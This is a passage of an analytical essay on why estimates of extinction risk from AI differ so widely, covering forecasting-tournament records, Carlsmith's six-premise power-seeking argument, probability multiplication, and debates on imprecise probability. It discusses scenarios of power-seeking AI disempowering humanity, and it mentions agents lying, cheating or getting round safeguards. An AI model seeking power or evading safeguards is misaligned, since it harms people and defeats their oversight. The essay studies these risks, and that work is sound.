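If people start from different assumptions, events may eventually show whose are better. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred. These outcomes include three scores on standard tests of language models.

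| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

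Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. But all four depend on how quickly the same kind of system improved, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would. If they were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

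The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected faster change in their own fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

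The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, a modest link could easily have gone undetected. So far, though, neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

More recent results on AI agree with the four in the table. Todd compares forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026, and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Experts also made some very large errors. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about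 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026. That forecast comes from the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, which is newer evidence of researchers' opinions than the 2023 answers.

A worried person can fairly say that these errors undermine the most vulnerable of the sceptics' main arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, so their forecasts of how fast AI will progress deserve little trust. A date of 2450 for AI's rise to dominance depends heavily on that pace.

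But speed is only one part of the risk. A mathematics medal does not show whether AI systems will have harmful goals, whether people will respond in time, or whether a hostile system could kill everyone. The superforecasters' answers give a rough idea of how much speed matters to them. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38 to 1 percent when they assumed AGI by 2070, a factor of about 2.6. Among those who answered the closing survey, the factor was just over four. Even the larger increase would close less than a third of the final gap in the 2023 study, measured in orders of magnitude. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, which fits the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly.

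The record therefore gives sceptics good reason to bring their dates forward and raise their estimates several-fold, but not to adopt 20 percent. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent, but this question is also about how fast AI advances.

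### A newcomer's change of mind

The people in these studies had mostly settled on a view before they met. A newcomer may be more likely to change their mind, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers did. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the arguments as layers, with the objections people think of immediately at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and so on. In January 2025 he spent three hours in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing mainly that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone, an objection he now places in the bottom layer.

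Gowers doesn't credit the conversation with changing his mind. He had avoided the subject, partly because he feared what he would have to do if he came to believe in the danger. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, left mathematical research for AI safety. He asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute, and Gowers agreed and decided he ought to think harder about the risk. Another mathematician later gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had resisted reading it, but he finished it within a day.

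Gowers's story fits the finding that people learn most from those they already trust, since respected colleagues got him to look at the arguments and three hours with a leading advocate had not. It also suggests that unfamiliarity explains some people's first objections, though the link between familiarity and worry in Field's survey was weak. But the sceptics in the 2023 study had read the standard replies and could repeat them, and still put the risk near 0.1 percent. Gowers has not adopted Yudkowsky's view, and writes that he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position.

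## Can small differences of opinion add up to a very wide spread?

A catastrophe usually requires several things to happen in turn. Its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first happens, and so on, so moderate differences of opinion about each step can multiply into a very large difference in the total. There may therefore be no single big question that divides people on AI risk, though they often look for one, as the participants in the 2023 study did.

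The table shows the totals for three people who each give every step the same probability.

| Probability of each step | Total for two steps | Total for six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.0064% |

For any single step, the highest answer is 4.5 times the lowest. When each person's answers are multiplied together, the highest and lowest combined estimates differ by a factor of about 20 over two steps and about 8,300 over six. The person who says 50 percent each time has no strong opinion about any step, but their six-step estimate is 34 times smaller than the most worried person's.

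### Why the errors multiply

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. If an estimate is made by multiplying several steps and each step has an independent error, those errors add up in the logarithm of the result. Such sums tend towards a bell curve as the number of steps grows. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution, which can easily span several orders of magnitude, so titotal is not surprised that estimates of existential risk vary so much.

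The lognormal shape is only approximate here, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. Raising a step from 60 percent to certainty increases the overall estimate by two thirds, while lowering it can shrink the estimate by any factor. Estimates should therefore extend much further below the median than above it, as the AI estimates in the 2022 tournament did.

The spread also depends on whether the same people give low answers at every step, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose answers to each of six steps typically differ from the middle answer by a factor of two. If each person's answers are unrelated, their final estimates will typically differ from the middle estimate by a factor of about 5.5 (two to the power of the square root of six). If each person leans the same way at every step, like the three people in the table, the factor is 64.

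In the tournament, a typical answer on AI extinction differed from the median by a factor of about 50. Multiplying the probabilities of six steps could produce that spread if people typically differed by a factor of five on each step, with no consistent lean toward high or low estimates. If each person leaned consistently high or low, a factor of just under two per step would be enough. But participants gave only overall probabilities, so nobody knows how many steps they had in mind.

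### Does AI involve more steps than other risks?

Multiplication can explain why AI estimates vary more than nuclear ones only if the AI argument has more steps, or more doubtful ones. It isn't obvious that it has more steps. For a nuclear war to end humanity, states have to start one, it has to spread to many cities, the fires have to lift enough soot to block the sun, harvests have to fail for years, and the last survivors in remote places have to die. For an engineered pandemic to do so, people have to be able to make the pathogen and willing to release it, it has to be both deadly and contagious enough, quarantine and medicine have to fail, and isolated people have to die too. Even for an asteroid, titotal counts three steps: it has to be on course for Earth, people have to fail to deflect it, and the impact has to leave no survivors.

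Anyone could make these lists of steps longer or shorter, so the uncertainty about each step probably matters more than the number of steps. Eighty years of crises give some idea of how often nuclear wars nearly start, and scientists can model the smoke a war would produce. Most steps in the AI argument, however, concern systems that did not exist when people made the estimates.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes a computer model of the AI argument, says that two experts asked for the same probability may well answer 15 and 80 percent. It calls this abnormal in other fields, since two meteorologists would rarely disagree so much about rain. But nuclear specialists, who unlike meteorologists don't find out the next day whether they were right, also disagree widely. The middle half of their estimates for a deliberate detonation by 2030 spanned a factor of 100.

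Greater doubt about each step is a plausible reason for the wider spread of AI estimates, but this is hard to check because nobody seems to have asked the same people for step-by-step estimates of all three risks.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a real example, because many other people have estimated the probabilities of the same steps. Carlsmith divides the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones are true. The table compares his 2021 probabilities with the range of answers from ten reviewers and the 2023 medians from a panel of superforecasters who reviewed the report.

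| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | The same, without Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 10–90% | 10–90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 50–90% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 0.1–80% | 15–80% | 58% |
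| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 10–95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5–95% | 20–95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 0.4–65% | 1% |

The table leaves out two other reviewers. Soares merged several premises and arrived at more than 77 percent. An anonymous computer scientist mostly gave upper and lower limits, may have misread one premise, and arrived at less than 0.001 percent.

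Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to 5.1 percent. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also writes that his central estimate varied tenfold, between 1 and 10 percent, with his mood.

When Carlsmith later raised his estimate above 10 percent, he did not publish new figures for the premises, but small changes would have been enough. Raising the first five to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent roughly doubles the total, and none of them rises by more than 11 points. Someone who saw only his overall estimate might think he had changed his mind about something important.

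Multiplying estimates for the six premises can produce a wide spread even when no reviewer gives an extreme answer. The nine reviewers in the table other than Thorstad never differ by more than a factor of ten on any premise, yet their highest overall estimate is about 160 times their lowest.

Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mainly because of two answers. He put the third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, at 0.1 percent and the fifth, on disempowerment, at 0.5 percent, where Carlsmith put both at 40 percent. Those two differences lower the total by a factor of 32,000, and the other four premises together lower it by a factor of only about 7. So small disagreements can account for roughly two of the six orders of magnitude in the reviewers' spread, but most of the rest comes from a very large disagreement about two premises.

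Individual reviewers also tended to lean the same way on several premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the 65 percent estimate, assigned at least 75 percent to every premise, while Ben Garfinkel, who gave the 0.4 percent estimate, assigned lower probabilities than Carlsmith to five of the six. *A Model-based Approach* fits a curve to the range of reviewers' answers. The curve implies that only about 5 percent of experts would put the risk above 27 percent, but three of the twelve reviewers did. A likely reason for the gap is that the curve treats the premises separately and so doesn't account for people who are pessimistic about all of them.

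The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises. They thought such systems were more likely to arrive by 2070, and that safe ones would be harder to build. Their doubts were about the later premises, that failures would do enormous damage and that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. Convincing this panel that AI will advance quickly would have changed little, since they already put that premise at 80 percent.

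The reviewers' median also depends on whether you multiply the premises' probabilities before or after taking medians. *A Model-based Approach* gives a median of 9.15 percent for the reviewers, but the middle two of the twelve overall estimates are 2 and 3.5 percent. The higher figure probably comes from taking the median for each premise first, since multiplying those medians gives roughly 10 percent. For the superforecasters, multiplying the medians for the six premises gives a lower figure instead, 0.2 percent, which is a fifth of their overall estimate.

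### Six stages of doom

In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, including the first state contests, the thinning of the field and the party establishment's resistance. He assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which gives about a 1.6 percent chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been much too low.

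titotal thinks the likeliest mistake was to ignore the links between stages. A candidate who survives the first few has shown a kind of appeal that helps in the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that a candidate has lasting appeal and survives each stage with 90 percent probability, or lacks it and survives each with 10 percent. Before the race starts, the chance of surviving any particular stage is 50 percent, just as Silver assumed. But the chance of surviving all six is about 27 percent, because a candidate who gets through the first stage probably has the appeal, and then has an 82 percent chance of getting through the second.

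One surprising result can't prove that a 2 percent forecast was wrong. titotal adds that ignoring the stages would have led forecasters to overrate earlier outsiders, such as Herman Cain, whose popularity soon faded. The error was to use 50 percent for the later stages after assuming success in the earlier ones.

Carlsmith formally avoids that error, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But he warns that people may find it hard to imagine having learned that they are true. If the fifth premise is true, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, even though everyone had reasons to prevent it. Someone who pictured that world might be much more pessimistic about stopping the AI systems than someone who considered the question without the earlier premises in mind.

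He also suspects that people avoid very high probabilities, so that each added premise lowers the total. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is weak reassurance, because he had deliberately kept the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. Using fewer premises can also make it easy to overlook that a single broad premise requires several things to happen.

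### Sampling from the range of opinion

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written in 2022 for an essay contest, goes further and argues that such multiplication makes a low risk more likely than most people in the field believe. It borrows a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when many calculations imply there should be plenty. Those calculations multiply a best guess for each of several factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead drew a value for each factor at random from the range of published guesses, many times over, to see how often the result was an empty universe.

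The essay applies this to a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The questions were modelled on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI is invented and set no 2070 deadline. Multiplying the group's typical answers gave an 18.7 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The essay also reports 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied one randomly chosen person's answer to the first question by another's answer to the second, and so on.

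When probabilities are multiplied together, a single low draw makes the product small. Four draws of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and a further draw of 100 percent leaves that result unchanged. This is why the median simulation came out at just under 3 percent, although about one in twenty came out at 50 percent or more. The arithmetic mean was 9.65 percent.

The essay's headline figure, 1.6 percent, is lower than both. It is a geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of numbers instead of the numbers themselves, so the geometric mean of 0.1 and 10 percent is 1 percent, while the ordinary mean is about 5 percent. From these results the essay concludes that we probably live in a "low-risk world", though it still describes a 1.6 percent risk as too high for comfort.

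Readers replying to *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version posted on a forum, raised an objection that seems decisive against its headline figure of 1.6 percent. If a coin toss has decided whether the risk is 3 or 33 percent, and you can't see the coin, your probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, 18 percent. In the essay's own results, about 7.6 percent of the simulations came out above 35 percent, and those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total risk, more than the headline figure.

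The analogy with aliens fails when the results are averaged. The question there was whether any civilisations exist, so an average of five billion is misleading if there is an even chance of ten billion and of none. Each AI simulation already gives a probability of catastrophe, so averaging the results answers the question directly.

Another commenter noticed that the simulations weren't needed to find that average, because when the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The essay's author checked this by multiplying the mean answers to the six questions and got 9.74 percent, almost the same as the average from the simulations. The earlier 18.7 percent came from multiplying a different kind of average, so a good deal of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent is due to the choice of averages.

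The author replied that the distribution matters more than any average. Suppose your house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, and you then learn that the chance is 50 percent for houses wired by one local electrician and 1 percent for all others. It would make sense to find out who wired yours before buying expensive insurance. This is a good reason to investigate which steps are dangerous, but it doesn't reduce the present risk.

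It also assumes that the low and high results describe different possible states of the world, when they describe different people's opinions. One respondent might think survival depends on something like a coin toss. Another might think that controlling AI is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99 percent chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1 percent chance. Only the second thinks the world could be either low-risk or high-risk, but both would answer 50 percent, so the range of survey answers can't show how likely a low-risk world is. Almost everyone surveyed thought the overall risk was higher than 1.6 percent.

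The random draws also mix answers from different respondents. The essay itself describes its method as "incredibly brittle" if the steps are linked. Five of the 42 respondents gave exactly one probability below 10 percent, but another five gave two or more, which suggests that some people are optimistic about several steps at once. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives a mean of 17.3 percent, compared with less than 10 percent when answers are mixed. The geometric mean rises only from 1.6 to 2.3 percent.

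A few unusually low answers also pulled the geometric mean down considerably. It rose to about 7 percent when the author removed outlying answers at a reader's suggestion. The simulations still help explain disagreement, because they show how a group whose typical answers are fairly high can contain many very low totals, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

### Routes that the steps leave out

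Multiplying the premises gives the probability of one route to disaster, and other routes can only add to the total risk. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises exactly. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, gave 30 percent for the report's question and 35 to 40 percent for any kind of existential catastrophe from AI.

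Lifland's more fundamental objection, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, is that the report examines how humanity might fall into catastrophe, when it could have examined how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly argues that survival may require developers to solve several technical problems, every company to use the solutions, and governments to restrain anyone who won't. If all of these are necessary, each added step lowers the chance of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe.

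Someone with no strong opinions might give each of six steps a 50 percent chance. If catastrophe requires all six, the risk comes out at 1.6 percent, but if safety requires all six, it comes out at 98.4 percent. Neither result is much evidence about AI, since both come mostly from the decision to list six steps and answer 50 percent to each. One commenter on the essay guessed that a survey built around the many ways to fail would produce far higher estimates, and thought those would be just as unreliable.

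The essay's author replied that people who prefer such a model should publish one, since a search had found only Carlsmith's. That was a fair criticism in 2022. Growiec and Prettner's 2026 formula addresses it slightly, because it allows for AI's goals being wrong from the start or going wrong later.

This choice of framing could widen the spread a good deal. If sceptics list what an AI system would have to achieve to cause a catastrophe, and worriers list what humanity would have to achieve to prevent one, they may agree about many facts and still reach opposite conclusions. People estimating the risk of nuclear war usually start from a world that has avoided it for eighty years, so they are less tempted to treat survival as the outcome that needs explaining.

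### No lowest probability, and a habit of saying 5 percent

Very low estimates can also differ enormously just because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. One sceptic may put AI extinction at one in 100,000 and another at one in 100 billion. The first estimate is a million times the second, a wider gap in ratio terms than the one between Carlsmith and Thorstad. Yet both sceptics think extinction won't happen, and neither is likely to worry about it or change careers because of it.

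They would disagree in practice only if they multiplied their estimates by the number of lives at stake. For eight billion people, the first estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths and the second less than one. Probably few people who give such figures chose them with that calculation in mind, so some of the largest ratios in the surveys may be between people who would act the same way. Nuclear estimates can also be arbitrarily small, so this can explain part of the spread for every risk, but not why the spread is wider for AI.

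Other people give much less extreme numbers out of modesty. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure of anything about them, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed has treated his ignorance of the probability as a reason to think it is substantial. Nobody knows the exact chance that Vladimir Putin will die next year by slipping on a banana peel, but everyone can be confident it is far below 5 percent.

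The habit can also affect people who know the subject. titotal quotes a forum post that called it overconfident to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal disagrees, because the plot would be very expensive, dozens or hundreds of people would have to cooperate in mass murder, and the plotters would have to hit Earth, while defenders would only have to make the asteroid miss.

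Modest people and confident sceptics can therefore be equally unworried and still give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. The 5 percent median among AI researchers in 2023 could partly reflect this kind of modesty, though people who had thought hard about the question could also have arrived at 5 percent.

The same modesty lowers estimates that people build step by step. Someone who never gives any premise more than 95 percent cannot put a catastrophe that depends on six premises above 74 percent, however strong the evidence for each one.

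## Does the spread show that the probability cannot be known?

Multiplying uncertain estimates for several steps can explain a wide spread only if each step has a probability to estimate. Some critics think nobody has a basis for any of these estimates, so the answers vary widely because no evidence constrains them. This could mean that the evidence supports a definite probability that people lack the skill to find, or that it doesn't support any particular number.

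### Risk, uncertainty and the umbrella

The second possibility is usually called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight 1921) distinguishes three kinds of probability. The chance of throwing a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a house will burn down comes from records of similar houses. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no comparable cases to count and must rely on judgment. Knight calls the first two kinds "risk" and the third "uncertainty".

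Knight also made two concessions that weaken the distinction. He wrote that the difference between statistics and judgment is "a matter of degree only", because nothing is absolutely unique and anyone can form a class of past cases by accepting a loose enough resemblance. He also held that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when someone faces an isolated case. It matters to a business because a business can pool many measurable risks and treat the losses as a regular cost. Human extinction is an isolated case that nobody can pool in this way, so even on Knight's view, calling it "uncertain" does little to settle how to act.

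John Maynard Keynes went further in the same year. He denied that every probability has a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, and thought that sometimes we cannot even say which of two probabilities is greater. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, rain might be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and he advised deciding on a whim whether to take an umbrella on a walk.

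AI could be a similar case. Rapid progress is a reason to worry and the lack of any past AI catastrophe is a reason not to, but there may be no common scale for weighing them. Two people could then give very different estimates without either making a mistake. The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) disagreed with Keynes, arguing that a probability can have a numerical value even when our reasoning is too weak to find it. A wide spread fits both views, because estimates would also scatter around a true value that people couldn't work out.

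### Ellsberg's urns

Forty years later, the economist Daniel Ellsberg suggested a way to test whether people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each with 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

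With either urn, most people don't mind which colour they bet on. But whether they have to bet on red or black, most prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture.

No probability can explain both choices. Let *r* be a person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, *r* must be below 0.5. If they also prefer it when betting on black, 1 − *r* must be below 0.5, so *r* must be above 0.5.

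Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he mostly asked colleagues about hypothetical choices. But the pattern held when he supposed that people had seen a sample of two red and two black balls. Some people changed their answers once they saw the contradiction, but others kept them, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose rules of rational choice those answers broke.

Ellsberg concluded that people care about the quality of their information as well as what it suggests. He called a lack of good information "ambiguity". Knight had similarly separated forming an estimate from judging how reliable it is. A p(doom) of 5 percent gives only the estimate, so it could come from someone who has researched the subject for years or someone who knows nothing about it.

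### Bets and ranges

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, often reply that people's choices commit them to probabilities whether they like it or not. *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley 2012) gives the example of an urn with 30 red and 70 yellow marbles. A reasonable person should pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if the next marble is yellow. If they would also pay 40 pence for a ticket on red, the two tickets would cost £1.10 and return £1 whichever colour is drawn. To avoid sure losses like this, a person's prices must obey the laws of probability.

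On this view, someone who refuses to state a p(doom) reveals one by acting. Suppose a government rejects a $10 billion programme it believes would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If it values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the programme is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds about 1 in 80,000. By rejecting the programme, the government acts as if the risk were lower than that.

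This argument is weaker than it looks. The government might doubt that the programme would work, and people who choose like Ellsberg's colleagues don't act on any single probability. Someone who bets on extinction also can't collect if they win. The bet could instead pay them first. Leaving aside interest, someone who sees an even chance of extinction within ten years should accept $100 now in return for repaying up to $200 in ten years if humanity survives. But someone might also accept because they needed the money.

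A middle position replaces the single number with a range. *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that this approach represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, so each claim has a lowest and a highest probability. For the unknown urn, the probability of red could range from 0 to 100 percent. A person who compares bets by their worst case can then prefer the known urn, whichever colour they are betting on, without contradiction.

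A range of probabilities suits thin evidence, but using one can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose a ball is either red or black. One bet wins $15 if it is red and loses $10 if it is black, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose probability of red runs from 10 to 90 percent might consider each bet separately and reject both, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, and so miss the $5.

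A very wide range also makes it difficult to learn from evidence. If someone starts with a range of 0.001 to 99.999 percent, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten moves it to 0.01 to 99.9999 percent, which is almost as uninformative. To learn much from ordinary evidence, a person has to exclude some possibilities at the start, and people will disagree about which ones.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

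*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a more limited claim than Keynes did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and don't mind researchers or companies making AI forecasts. They object to governments relying on them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. A forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, deducing it from a theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

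Counting past cases requires a reference class, the set of events that the forecaster treats as similar. Car insurers have good ones, and using different data might change a risk estimate by only about 20 percent. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Tetlock notes that Greece's possible exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

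Switching to degrees of belief doesn't avoid the problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that a version of it also affects subjective probabilities. Someone asked how strongly they believe in an AI catastrophe still has to decide what AI resembles, and the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about that.

Good theory helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI catastrophe. Researchers have tried to use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates rest on much weaker assumptions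 and don't address loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking rigorous quantitative methods.

The remaining justification is the forecaster's good record, but predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never answers below 1 percent. They calculate that the better forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of scoring higher under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

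Those figures overstate the difficulty, because they are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, their shared luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the first rule. Looking only at rare events would take even fewer. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, since correct ones would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time. But showing that an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is too high would take about 30,000 events, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

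Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about AI. They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the upper end of their range, because some rules impose an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens.

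Someone unsure whether a low or a high figure is right should report the ordinary mean, though, so the point about scoring is not evidence of exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

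### Cotra's reply and others

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who is much more worried about extinction, accepts a good deal of this. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are real evidence. Scientific rules are similarly strict so that people with different starting beliefs can agree on the results. Cotra guesses that relaxing the rules for policy would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation.

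But strict rules are slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed. Cotra thinks AI could kill us while we wait for a similar consensus. One experiment found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed programmers down. When researchers tried to repeat it with later tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI, which ruined the comparison.

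The Arrhenius example makes speculation look more reliable than it is, because people remember him for being right and forget many speculations that were wrong. He also worked from the physics of heat and gases, so he had the kind of theory that Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasters lack. Cotra's comparison with courts is more useful. A juror can privately have good reason to think a defendant guilty on evidence that the court won't admit. In the same way, a p(doom) can be too poorly supported to justify a law and still be a reasonable belief.

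Cotra thinks scientists might agree about AI risk soon enough to support serious technical standards. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and those questions now have answers. Researchers can also study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting round safeguards. Even if scientists do agree, their agreement need not include a probability of extinction.

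A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty counts against their position as well as the opposing one. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a prediction about existential risk from AI. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

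A risk can deserve attention even when nobody can narrow down its probability. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, discuss a study that put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001 and 7 percent, with 90 percent confidence. They argue that the high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention, though policymakers may conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows enough to act.

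Someone who refuses to give a probability still has to decide what to do. Keynes discusses an English court case about a beauty contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 prizes. One finalist lost her chance to compete and sued. The defence argued that nobody could calculate her chance of winning, partly because it depended on one man's taste. The court held that this didn't excuse the defendant from paying, and the jury awarded her £100. Governments likewise have to restrict AI or leave it alone, whatever they think of the estimates. The jury's task was easier, though, because it could start from the fact that there were 12 prizes for 50 finalists.

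Ignorance is also a poor reason for a very low estimate. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that an argument that AI can't cause extinction is sound. If the risk would be 1 percent were the argument wrong, the overall risk is at least 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. An estimate of one in a billion would require far more confidence in the argument. Extremely high estimates have the same problem. Nobody can consistently call the probability unknowable and also be sure that it is tiny, though this doesn't make 5 percent a safe answer to every unfamiliar question.

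### Disagreement without ignorance, and ignorance without disagreement

Ellsberg offers some support for inferring ambiguity from a wide spread. His signs of ambiguity include scanty or conflicting information, low confidence, and cases where the "expressed expectations of different individuals differ widely". AI catastrophe resembles two of his examples, the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

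But ignorance need not produce disagreement, as Ellsberg's urn shows. Most people have no preference between red and black in the urn whose contents are unknown, and if pressed for a probability of red, they would probably say 50 percent.

People can also disagree when each of them has a definite probability in mind. Two card players who see only their own hands may give different probabilities that a third player holds the ace of spades, and each can be exactly right given the cards that player has seen. People with different priors can likewise hold definite but very different beliefs about AI.

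Forecasters who copy one another can make a poorly understood risk look well understood. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future forecasters to start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament, especially if organisers again reward them for predicting one another's answers. AI estimates could then move closer together without any new evidence. Rowe and Beard warn that experts may also agree because they share a bias. Copying or shared bias could explain some of the closer agreement about nuclear war, although nobody has measured how much.

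The example of asteroids also weakens the inference. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of asteroid risk have much better support than those of other extinction risks. Yet in the tournament, estimates for asteroids and other non-human causes varied more than those for nuclear war. So people may give widely scattered answers even when good evidence exists, perhaps because they haven't read it or are unused to very small probabilities.

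### What else should be true if nobody can know?

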